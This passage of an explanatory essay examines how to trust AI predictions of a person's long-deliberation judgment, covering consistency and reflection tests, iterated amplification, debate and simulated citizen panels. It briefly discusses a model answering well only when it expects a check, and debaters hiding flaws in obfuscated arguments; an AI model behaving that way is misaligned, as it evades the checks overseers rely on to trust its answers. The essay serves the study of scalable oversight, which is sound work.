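- The chance that she will find out that most of the diverted cars would pass a school is 30%.
- If she finds this out, the chance of a rating above 0.5 is 20%.
- If she doesn't, the chance is 50%.

The last three numbers imply that the chance of a rating above 0.5 is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41, which contradicts the first number. The developer therefore knows, without waiting for the 1,000-hour rating, that at least one of the four numbers is wrong, but not which one.

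Such checks work even on systems that are far better than the people testing them, because a tester can spot an inconsistency without knowing the right answer. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human, on positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board should not change the evaluation. In 0.6% of 200,000 cases, its evaluations of a position and its rotated or mirrored version differed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In one example, turning the board changed a player's estimated chance of winning by 69%.

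Consistency may also be a sign of accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten checks on forecasts by language models. They measured each inconsistency by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from it. If a forecaster puts 60% on an event and 50% on its opposite, a trader who sells a one-dollar bet on each at those prices takes in $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens. (Their measure uses prices that move as the trader bets, so its values are smaller.) On questions that resolved in summer 2024, the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for a check on conditional probabilities, but some other checks carried little information.

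Paleka and colleagues suggest that the correlation might also hold for longer horizons, and have published 3,000 checks on forecasts for 2028. It would be useful if it also held for predictions of deliberation. But the correlation could arise simply because more capable models are better at both logic and forecasting. In that case, the checks would help a developer choose between a weak model and a strong one, but would help much less in choosing between two strong models that extend Ana's thinking in different ways.

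A predictor can also be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. For example, a predictor that treats every deliberation time T above 10 minutes as 10 minutes can pass every check in this family. Two predictors that disagree about the same question can also both pass, even if one is certain the answer is 0.9 and the other is certain it is 0.1.

The developer has to apply the checks to the predictor's probabilities about Ana, which must obey the laws of probability, and not to Ana's ratings, which may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose that even after 1,000 hours of deliberation she would rate the plan 0.7 when its title is "a street for people" and 0.5 when it is "a ban on cars". A predictor that gives the same rating for both titles looks more rational, but it is wrong about at least one of them.

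### Whether the forecasts drift

The reflection test applies the same logic across time. If Ana has good reason to expect that she will be more confident of something tomorrow, she should be more confident now. For a calibrated thinker,

present probability = average of the probabilities she might have later, weighted by how likely she is to reach each.

Suppose that after 10 minutes she gives a 30% chance that most of the diverted cars would pass the school. She is about to see a traffic count, which she thinks has a 25% chance of raising her probability to 90% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 10%. The average is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%, which equals her current probability, so she passes. If she thought the two results equally likely, the average would be 50%, and she would have no good reason to stay at 30% until the count arrived.

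Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the property to test how language models reason. A separate model read each step of the reasoning and judged, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly it favoured a given answer. He and colleagues then fitted a straight line:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant.

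The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be close to 0 for a calibrated reasoner. If it is positive, a model that already leans towards yes tends to move further towards yes regardless of the evidence, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

The researchers tested six models with three kinds of prompt on forecasting questions, opinions posted online to invite counterarguments, and decisions about academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. It averaged 0.04 per step on forecasts, 0.09 on papers and 0.10 on the opinions, many of which were about values. With a score of 0.10, a model that starts at 0.8 moves about 0.04 further up per step than one that starts at 0.4. On the forecasting questions, higher scores went with less accurate answers. The models date from 2024 and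 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a predictor that reasons about a street plan would face the kind of question on which entrenchment was worst.

A model can score 0 and still be biased. If it raised every probability by 0.1 at each step, its slope would be 0 because all of the drift would be in the constant. Random noise in the measurements lowers the slope. If noise makes up a fifth of the variation in the earlier beliefs, even a perfect reasoner will score −0.2. This effect makes the positive scores more convincing, but it would be a problem with human answers, which are noisy.

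Real people would probably fail the test because of bias as well as noise. He and colleagues point to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already thinks. Ana may have a different bias. If she nearly always thinks of costs after benefits, as she did with the delivery vans, her ratings will usually fall, and anyone who knows her can predict this. A faithful predictor has to reproduce that fall, so it will fail the test too.

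The proposal depends on such failures. If each of Ana's quick answers already equaled the average of her possible later ones, nobody who knew only what she knew could achieve a lower expected squared error than by repeating her quick answer. The test is also wrong for changes of taste. If Ana expects that a month on a car-free street would change her tastes and raise her rating, she needn't raise it today, because she may not want to defer to her future tastes.

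It is better to apply the test to the predictor's forecasts of a single fixed target. For example, we could collect an hour of notes and ratings from each of 200 people. We would show the predictor the first 10 minutes of each record and ask it to forecast the person's 1,000-hour rating, then show it the full hour and ask again. A calibrated predictor may change individual forecasts a lot, but the average change should be zero. If the forecasts drop by 0.08 on average, the first ones were too high, judged by the second ones. The test would detect a predictor that repeats each person's last answer if people's ratings tend to drop from minute 10 to minute 60. It would not detect a predictor that answers 0.55 every time, or any drift that begins after the records end.

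### What theorems about late answers guarantee

The developer applies all of these tests to a finished predictor. One might hope instead for a learning method guaranteed to get the long answers right eventually, as longer and longer deliberations come in. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) study a closely related problem in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. A learner has to predict the results of computations that are too big to run, and sees the results of smaller ones over time. The wait between a prediction and its answer grows without limit.

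The usual way of comparing forecasters, by their average loss, can fail when outcomes are learned late. Suppose everyone predicts the first coin toss once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and learns how a coin fell only after making all the predictions about it. The best strategy is to say 50% each time, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per prediction. A gambler instead always says that heads is certain. If the first four coins fall tails, tails, tails, heads, then after 1,111 predictions the gambler's total loss is 1 + 10 + 100 = 111, and the sensible forecaster's is 278. If the fifth coin falls tails, the gambler's loss rises to 10,111 and the sensible forecaster's to 2,778. As more coins are tossed, the forecaster with the lower average loss keeps changing, so this comparison never establishes who is better.

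Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by scoring a prediction only if the forecaster made it after seeing the answer to the previous scored prediction, so each coin counts once, however many predictions depended on it. A developer could do the same with street plans by counting all ratings that depend on one unresolved fact about online shopping as a single case.

With this scoring rule, they construct a learner that chooses among a list of forecasters. They prove that if some forecaster on the list is optimal for a certain kind of question, the learner's predictions on those questions become as good as that forecaster's in the limit. The proof assumes that, with probability 1, every answer this forecaster predicts eventually arrives. Ana's 1,000-hour rating never arrives, so the theorem doesn't cover it. At best, the theorem covers a project in which people keep supplying longer deliberations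 forever. If no forecaster on the list is optimal, the learner isn't guaranteed to find the best one. Its probabilities for a statement and its opposite also need not add up to 1.

Logical induction, which the same three researchers and two colleagues published later in 2016, supplies some of what is missing. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and treats those probabilities as prices. It requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. As a result, the probabilities become consistent with each other, and present expectations come to match expected later ones, as in the reflection test. But these guarantees also hold only in the limit.

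A guarantee about the limit doesn't help a developer who has to act on a given date. A method that satisfies such a guarantee would still satisfy it if its first billion predictions were replaced with nonsense, because the limit would be the same. Garrabrant and colleagues give a bound on how long their learner takes, under extra assumptions, but say that even calling it "weak" would be too generous. This is because scored predictions can be very far apart. If each one has to wait until a date ten times as late as the one before, and the first answer arrives on day 1, the tenth arrives on day 1,000,000,000, almost three million years later.

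### How using the predictions undoes a test

Suppose a predictor has passed every test a developer can run, and the developer lets an AI system use it to pick the street plan with the highest predicted rating out of 1,000. The predictor is more likely to have overrated that plan than one of the 300 random cases in the held-out-time test, because picking the highest score favours plans whose scores are too high by mistake. The same happens when plans are picked by quick ratings.

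The effect is easiest to calculate when all the plans are equally good. Suppose Ana would give each of them 0.60 after 1,000 hours, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 1,000 plans, the largest error averages about 3.2 standard deviations, so the winning plan will have a predicted rating of about 0.76. The largest error would average about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans and 4.9 with a million.

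This predictor is good enough to pass the earlier test. It misses by more than 0.15 on only 0.27% of random plans, well below the 1% bound, and has a 44% chance of getting through 300 cases without a disagreement. But the winning plan, which the council would build, is rated more than 0.15 too high about 74% of the time.

Choosing by prediction can still be worthwhile when the plans' true ratings differ. Suppose those ratings are spread around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the errors are as before. The winner's predicted rating is then about 0.86 and its true rating about 0.79, so the system has found an excellent plan even though the prediction is inflated. A developer who knew the size of the errors could correct for the inflation. The held-out-time test measures that size for predictions about 10 hours of deliberation, but no test can measure it for 1,000 hours.

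Real errors may also be far from normally distributed. Suppose that one plan in 500 has some feature, perhaps a well-written summary, that raises its predicted rating by 0.4 for no good reason. A random sample of 300 plans has a 55% chance of containing no such plan, so the test could easily miss the problem. A set of 1,000 plans has an 86% chance of containing at least one, and such a plan would probably have the highest predicted rating in the set.

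A system that designs its own plans can find such features even faster. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many serious failures in the chess engine Leela when they searched for positions that would make it contradict itself as when they drew positions at random. Consistency checks can also lose their value when somebody optimises for them. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers until they satisfy certain checks. It did better on those checks but not on the others, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

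A developer can partly repair the held-out-time test by running it on the plans that the system picks. If people spend 10 hours on each of 300 such plans and still agree with the predictions, the 1% bound applies to the plans the system picks. The developer would need to run a new test whenever the system searches through more plans, since a search through a million plans picks different ones from a search through a thousand.

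Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. If Ana hears that she will end up at 0.9, she may deliberate differently. Fluri and colleagues note that several different predictions might then each come true if announced, and that their checks don't handle this case.

### The premises behind a trusted prediction

A developer can be justifiably confident in a predicted 1,000-hour rating that an AI system has used to choose a plan only if every premise in this table is at least roughly true.

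| Premise | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The conditions of Ana's deliberation pick out one answer, or one distribution of answers | None for the choice of conditions. Repeating shorter deliberations under the same conditions shows how much the answers vary |
| The predictor matches people's answers at the times in its data | Ordinary held-out answers |
| Its error stays small at longer times | The held-out-time test, up to the longest time that anyone has paid for. None after that |
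| What would change Ana's mind later has left some trace in her short record | A test of surrogacy, if other people's long answers exist. Otherwise none |
| Ana's views develop like those of the people in the data | A comparison of her short answers with theirs. None for the long ones |
| The predictor's probabilities fit each other | Consistency checks |
| Its forecasts of the long answer don't drift in a predictable direction | The reflection test, for as long as the records run |
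| It follows the same rule when nobody can score the answer | None of these tests, because every scored answer is one that somebody could score |
| It is as accurate on the plans that the system picks as on random ones | The held-out-time test on picked plans, at affordable times. None at 1,000 hours |

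## Replacing one long extrapolation by short checked steps

The main alternative to predicting Ana's 1,000-hour rating all at once is to improve her answers in small steps. The developer gets an answer slightly better than she could reach alone, checks it, trains a model on answers like it, and uses that model to help her do slightly better again. Ana never spends more than, say, 10 minutes on a question, but her answers improve because she can consult a model that has learned from her earlier ones.

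### How one round works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call this iterated amplification. They write H for the human and X for the current model. Each round has two parts:

1. Amplification: H receives a question, breaks it into sub-questions, puts each one to a copy of X, and writes an answer after reading the replies.
2. Distillation: the developer trains X to give directly the answers that H reached with help.

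At the start X answers at random, so it can't help H and can learn only what H can do alone. Once X can handle easy questions, H can answer harder ones by dividing them into easy ones for X. X then learns to answer these harder questions, and the cycle repeats. H working with X always answers slightly better than X alone, so X always has something better to imitate.

To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how H chooses sub-questions and combines the replies. This model produces most of the training data for X. The second model should need far fewer examples from H than X would need to learn the whole task, because it only has to learn those two steps.

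As Ought points out, distillation in the early rounds is similar to predicting slow judgments. The important difference is that in 10 minutes, Ana can use X's help to produce any of the answers that X has to predict.

### Two rounds on the street plan

Suppose the developer already has a model, X₀, that predicts Ana's 10-minute answers well. Working alone for 10 minutes, she rated the plan 0.55.

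In the first round, Ana takes another 10 minutes and asks X₀ three sub-questions: whether the shops could take deliveries before 10 a.m., where the diverted cars would go, and whether shops in other towns lost trade. X₀ gives the answers she would have written after 10 minutes on each. According to these answers, most shops could take early deliveries, most of the cars would pass the school, and shops elsewhere lost some trade at first but later recovered. Ana now worries less about the vans and more about the school, and lowers her rating to 0.50. She answers many other questions in the same way, and the developer trains X₁ to give such answers directly.

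In the second round, she asks X₁ how serious the traffic past the school would be. X₁ answers as Ana would have with the help of X₀, so its reply already reflects how many children walk to school, whether a crossing would protect them, and whether a one-way system could divert the cars. The one-way system looks workable. After two more sub-questions, Ana rates the plan 0.65, and the developer trains X₂ on answers of this quality.

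The first-round rating draws on 40 minutes of thought, 10 of Ana's own and 30 that X₀ predicted. The second draws on 10 + 3 × 40 = 130 minutes. After n rounds the total is

10 × (1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3ⁿ) = 5 × (3ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) minutes,

which passes 1,000 hours in the eighth round. This assumes that each reply is as good as the thinking it replaces and that no two replies cover the same ground.

Checking a round takes the same time however far the process has gone. To test X₂, the developer picks 300 questions at random, has Ana answer each with the help of X₁, and compares her answers with X₂'s. That takes 50 hours, as would the same test in the eighth round. Getting 300 answers after 1,000 hours of deliberation on each would take 300,000 hours.

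Dividing the question still leaves value judgments to make. Christiano and colleagues discuss the similar example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. Sub-questions about cost and usefulness help, but somebody still has to weigh immediate costs against distant ones. They hope X will learn how the person makes such judgments while it learns to answer the factual parts.

Ana also can't find out how many vans use the street by splitting the question into smaller ones. Christiano replies on Arbital that in such a case the right answer to "What should I do?" may be to run an experiment. If the council needs a traffic count, a good system should recommend one before it rates the plan.

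### Christiano's log of questions and answers

The same article describes an earlier version of the method, which aims at considered judgment, the answers that survive reconsideration with those answers to hand. It runs continuously instead of in rounds. Christiano assumes a very powerful program called Predict, which reads a sequence of entries and predicts the next one. The system keeps a log, L, of questions, each followed by the answer Ana gave. To answer a new question Q, it adds Q to a copy of the log and predicts what comes next:

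J(Q) = Predict(L + Q).

With probability 99%, the system simply returns this prediction. With probability 1%, it also asks for Ana's help:

1. The system computes its answer to the user's question as usual.
2. It generates a random training question.
3. Ana answers the training question, consulting J as often as she likes.
4. The system adds the training question and her answer to the log.

The log entry after each question is what Ana wrote with J's help. So if Predict were perfect, J would return exactly what she would write after consulting J, which is the condition for considered judgment.

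At 1,000 questions a day, Ana would answer ten training questions, which at 10 minutes each would take her 100 minutes a day. Christiano's version gives her a few days per question, so keeping up that rate would need a large staff of people like her. He says similar tricks can reduce the workload further.

### Why random training questions fail

Nearly all the computer files that count as questions in Christiano's set-up are gibberish. If one random question in 100,000 makes sense, a predictor could answer 99.999% of its training questions correctly and still get every meaningful question wrong.

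If thousands of coin tosses happened to spell out a sensible question about street plans, Ana might also reasonably suspect a trick and answer differently than she would if a colleague had asked. A developer could hardly test this, because such questions almost never come up.

To repair this, Christiano has Predict generate the training questions by imitating the questions that J really receives. He marks each log entry with a 0 or a 1. A 0 precedes a question with Ana's answer, and a 1 precedes a question alone, asked either by a user or by Ana while working on something else. To get a training question, the system adds a 1 to the end of a copy of the log and lets Predict continue. Ana answers the generated question with J's help. The system then tosses a coin to decide whether to log a 0 followed by this question and her answer, or a 1 followed by a question that J has just received.

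If 30% of the questions put to J concern traffic, about 30% of the training questions will too, including the small sub-questions that only Ana asks. The predictor is therefore trained on the same mix of questions it has to answer, provided it imitates that mix well.

Matching the mix gives little practice on rare questions, however important they are. If one question in a million is about closing a hospital and Ana answers ten training questions a day, she will get one about once every 270 years. A developer would have to add such questions deliberately. The 2018 version also leaves this choice to the designer, who has to make the training questions broad enough to include every kind of sub-question.

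### How errors build up

With three useful sub-questions each time, eight rounds were enough to pass 1,000 hours. Suppose that the replies overlap and each round only doubles the thought behind an answer. Going from 10 minutes to 1,000 hours then takes 13 rounds. If each round has a 2% chance of introducing an error that nobody corrects, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

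1 − 0.98¹³ ≈ 23%.

If the errors are not independent, the figure could range from 2%, if they always occur together, to 26%, if they never do. Keeping the total below 1% would require an error rate of less than 0.08% per round.

These errors survive to the end, and many more would occur along the way. Eight rounds with three sub-questions each combine 9,841 10-minute pieces of thought. If 2% of them contained a mistake, every final rating would have about 197 mistakes behind it, so most of them would have to be harmless or get corrected.

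An older experiment shows how quickly uncorrected mistakes add up. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* tested the language model GPT-3 on arithmetic problems with nested brackets, which it solved either directly or one part at a time. Working in parts, GPT-3 solved 66% of the problems with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. Answering directly, it solved 15%, 4% and 2%. Dividing the problems greatly improved accuracy at every level, but accuracy still fell steeply as nesting increased. Today's models would do far better on these problems, but any process that needs every step to be right has the same weakness.

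As with considered judgment, checking helps only if it removes errors faster than it adds them. The next table shows this for the 2% error rate, with one check per round.

| Check | Error rate per round | Chance of an error in 13 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2.0% | 23% |
| Catches three-quarters of errors, spoils 0.1% of correct answers | 0.6% | 7.5% |
| Catches half of errors, spoils 2% of correct answers | 3.0% | 32% |

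A check that catches half of all errors makes the results worse here, because correct answers are so common that spoiling even a few of them outweighs the benefit of catching errors.

Christiano expects careful people to pass this test, at least if they have crossed the threshold he calls universality. He has in mind people with a few days for each question, so Ana's 10 minutes may be too short.

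His argument also depends on the checks catching mistakes that the original thinking missed. If two checks each catch three-quarters of errors and fail independently, only a sixteenth of the errors get past both. But Ana and a model trained on her answers are likely to overlook the same things. If she never thinks about people who can't walk far, ten copies of the model asked to look for problems may all leave these people out.

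### Thought that may not divide

The strategy relies on short pieces of thought adding up to something like a long deliberation. Some thinking may not divide this way. Ana might need three weeks of reading about traffic before she could tell which part of a report matters, and someone with 10 minutes couldn't get that skill from a page of notes.

New concepts cause a similar difficulty. Suppose that after a month of visits, the Ana who deliberates for 1,000 hours starts thinking of the street as a room instead of a route, and this changes how she weighs everything else. An Ana with 10 minutes looks at only a small part of the evidence, so she may never have enough of it in mind at once to come up with the idea.

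Christiano and colleagues reply that working together only has to help a little. If ten copies of X do 10% better than one, X still has something better to learn from. The copies can also work one after another. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite rivalries and conflicting incentives, which the copies don't have. Progress is therefore plausible, but if each round added only 10% to the thought behind an answer, covering the ratio of 6,000 would take 92 rounds. At the same 2% error rate, the chance of an uncorrected error would be 84%.

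They also point out that X doesn't have to work through a problem in pieces. Dividing the problem into sub-questions only produces training data, and X may learn from that data to treat the problem as a whole. This is a good reply to the worry about learning a field, because a model already trained on the traffic literature can use that knowledge in every 10-minute session. But Ana then depends on expert judgments that she can't easily retrace, and she has to check them through further sub-questions.

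Christiano's best reply on new concepts is that Ana can search for them by asking which considerations she has overlooked or which framework suits the question. He expects that if he could ask unlimited questions of this kind, his considered judgment about physics would be about as good as contemporary physics. Ana then doesn't need to invent the idea of the street as a room, as long as she recognises its value when X suggests it. She might not recognise it in 10 minutes, because some ideas seem pointless until you have worked with them for a while.

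The pieces could also be longer. Ana could learn much more in three eight-hour days than in 10 minutes, but 300 checks would then take 7,200 hours per round.

### Experiments on dividing up work

The 2018 paper tested the training method on five puzzles. In one, a table maps each of 64 numbers to another, and the model has to find where a number ends up after up to 63 moves. A 40-move question can be split into two 20-move questions, the second starting where the first ends, and these can be split again until each covers a single move, which the table gives. A hand-written program did this splitting in place of a human.

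The model learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained directly on correct answers, and with about twice the computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed the program to demonstrate how to divide a question only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the task. So a model can learn to answer difficult questions without being trained on correct answers, if it learns from someone who can divide the questions reliably. Christiano and colleagues say this doesn't show whether people can divide real questions.

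Ought tried that with people, using two web apps described in its *Progress update* (2018). In Mosaic, people answered questions by asking sub-questions, which could lead to further sub-questions. Ought dropped this structure in Relay to see which strategies people would find for themselves.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, reports a late 2018 experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming problems. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Instead, each player had 10 minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who had not seen them before. In 48 hours of total work, the players started 40 problems and solved four.

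That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range for one person working alone. But the time was unevenly spread, and only 25 problems had more than five players in a row. Goldhaber and Evans don't treat this as a rigorous comparison, and they think players might improve with practice.

The individual problems are more informative than the total. On one of them, 41 players took turns working for nearly seven hours in all, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end. Finding it would have required understanding both the problem and the program, which nobody had time to do. Christiano's proposal relies on short checks to catch this kind of error.

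One player remembers spending all 10 minutes reading a ten-page document. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In some rounds, players tidied the notes instead of working on the problem, and one reader suggested explicitly assigning that job to one player in every few. Better notes would probably save time, but Ana would have to know which details later workers will need.

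In 2019 Ought turned from producing answers in pieces to judging other people's arguments in pieces. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* describes experiments with short arguments about film reviews, in which each participant saw one step of an argument but not the review or the other steps. Participants could expose some false claims by finding an implausible step. But they disagreed so often about which steps were valid that Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Ought expected larger argument trees, more kinds of evidence and different guidelines to help.

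Combining several weak helpers can partly make up for their individual mistakes. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains weak models on questions at a level people can label, combines them as each word is produced, and uses the result to supervise a stronger model. The stronger model improved on familiar and unfamiliar data. This suggests that Ana could do better with several differently trained models than with many copies of one, because the different models' mistakes would overlap less.

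### Debate as a way to check

In debate, a related method, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person with limited time judges between them. Each system has a reason to find the flaw in the other's argument, which could point Ana to the one line of code that matters. Amplification doesn't create this incentive, because separate copies of the model answer the sub-questions and none of them has a side to defend.

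Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read the story chose between the answers. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker language models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that the truth was easier to defend.

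The debaters could support their claims with verified quotations from the story, which gave the judges reliable evidence. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with language models as judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with a single AI adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. When the debaters had a text the judges couldn't see, the judges were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the debaters had no such text, the comparison with judges answering alone gave mixed results.

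A debater can also hide a flaw by making an argument so long that neither the opponent nor the judge can find the flaw. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments, after seeing it in debates between people about physics questions.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines a chain in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next checker. Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how well models of different strengths did in four games between an overseer and the system it oversees. They then calculated how often a chain would succeed in overseeing a system 400 Elo points stronger than the first checker. In chess, a player with that advantage scores about 91%. Even with the best number of steps, the success rate was 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games, which included finding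 a hidden flaw in code. Adding more, smaller steps therefore doesn't guarantee a safe chain.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. A debate could help Ana with the question of traffic past the school, just as it helped the judges of the stories. It could also show her the best case for each side on the value of a quiet street, but the developer would have no score to check whether she had chosen as she would after 1,000 hours.

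### What the steps test and what they assume

A direct prediction of Ana's 1,000-hour rating depends on the predictor's error staying small far beyond the training limit, which nobody can test. With short steps, the developer can test in every round whether the new model matches what Ana writes with the old model's help. An error rate below 1% would be evidence that it does in that round. The direct method can't provide this kind of evidence at 1,000 hours.

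The steps also make it harder for a model to answer well only when somebody will check. In Christiano's version, a random process that Predict can't foresee determines when Ana helps, so the system can't identify in advance which questions will lead to a check. This protects against repeated bad answers better than against a single disastrous one, because at a 1% rate of checks a single bad answer has a 99% chance of going unchecked.

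In exchange, the developer has to assume that steps which each pass their check will together lead to what Ana would conclude after 1,000 hours. X₈ may reproduce perfectly what Ana writes with the help of X₇, even though that answer misses something she would have found in the third month. The checks wouldn't detect the omission, because they compare each model only with Ana and her helper, not with Ana after the full 1,000 hours. If her sub-questions in the first round are poor and miss some considerations, later models can learn to answer those questions extremely well and still miss the same considerations.

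The developer can test this assumption over shorter times. Three rounds with three sub-questions each combine 400 minutes of thought. The developer could pay people to work on the same plans for 400 minutes without interruption and compare the two sets of ratings. Close agreement would be some evidence that short pieces of work can replace continuous thought over a working day. If the ratings differed, the developer would have to find out whether the people answering sub-questions had missed an insight or the people working without interruption had become tired. The comparison could not test deliberation longer than anyone could pay for.

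### Simulating a public deliberation

Jan Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, combines both approaches. Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, wanted AI systems to answer questions of value as a representative group of citizens would after discussing them. Assembling such a group costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody can do it for the millions of decisions an AI system faces. He proposed to simulate the discussions instead:

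1. Collect questions about values that AI systems need to answer, such as how a chatbot should respond to a controversial request.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate about them with AI assistants and with each other, and record everything. Each person also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape her views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given her description of herself.
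4. For a new question, have copies of the model deliberate as people with different backgrounds, then combine their conclusions by compromise or a vote.

Like the direct proposal, this approach trains a model on recorded deliberations and asks it for conclusions that nobody has reached. But the simulated discussions needn't last longer than the recorded ones, so the model mainly has to extrapolate to new questions and new groups of people. As in amplification, people leave much of the research to AI assistants and concentrate on value judgments.

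Outcomes can also still be checked. Leike considers the usual training loss uninformative here, because it mostly measures whether the model chose the same words. He prefers to ask participants how well the model represents them or, best of all, to compare a simulated group's decision with a real group's. He wants such comparisons to continue while the system is in use. They work only if the simulated people correspond to real people who can meet, so a simulated panel member whose background matches nobody available could not be checked this way.

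Both the proposal and Ana's case depend on simulating people who learn about a difficult subject and change their minds, a skill Leike thought models lacked in 2023. He also worried that making the simulated people cleverer could alter their values, since education changes the values of real people. He therefore wanted the simulation to represent people's present values. When people's views changed, the developer would record new deliberations and retrain the model. This avoids guessing where long reflection would lead, but the system's moral views could then improve no faster than people's do.

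Leike intended the simulated groups as a cheap approximation and wanted people to take part in the important decisions. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) is stricter. It argues for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions, because taking part in them has value beyond the result. The more promising uses it describes are helping people find information and hold leaders to account. For the shopping street, a council could respect both views by running hundreds of simulated panels to see which objections come up, then putting those objections to a real panel of residents before it votes.
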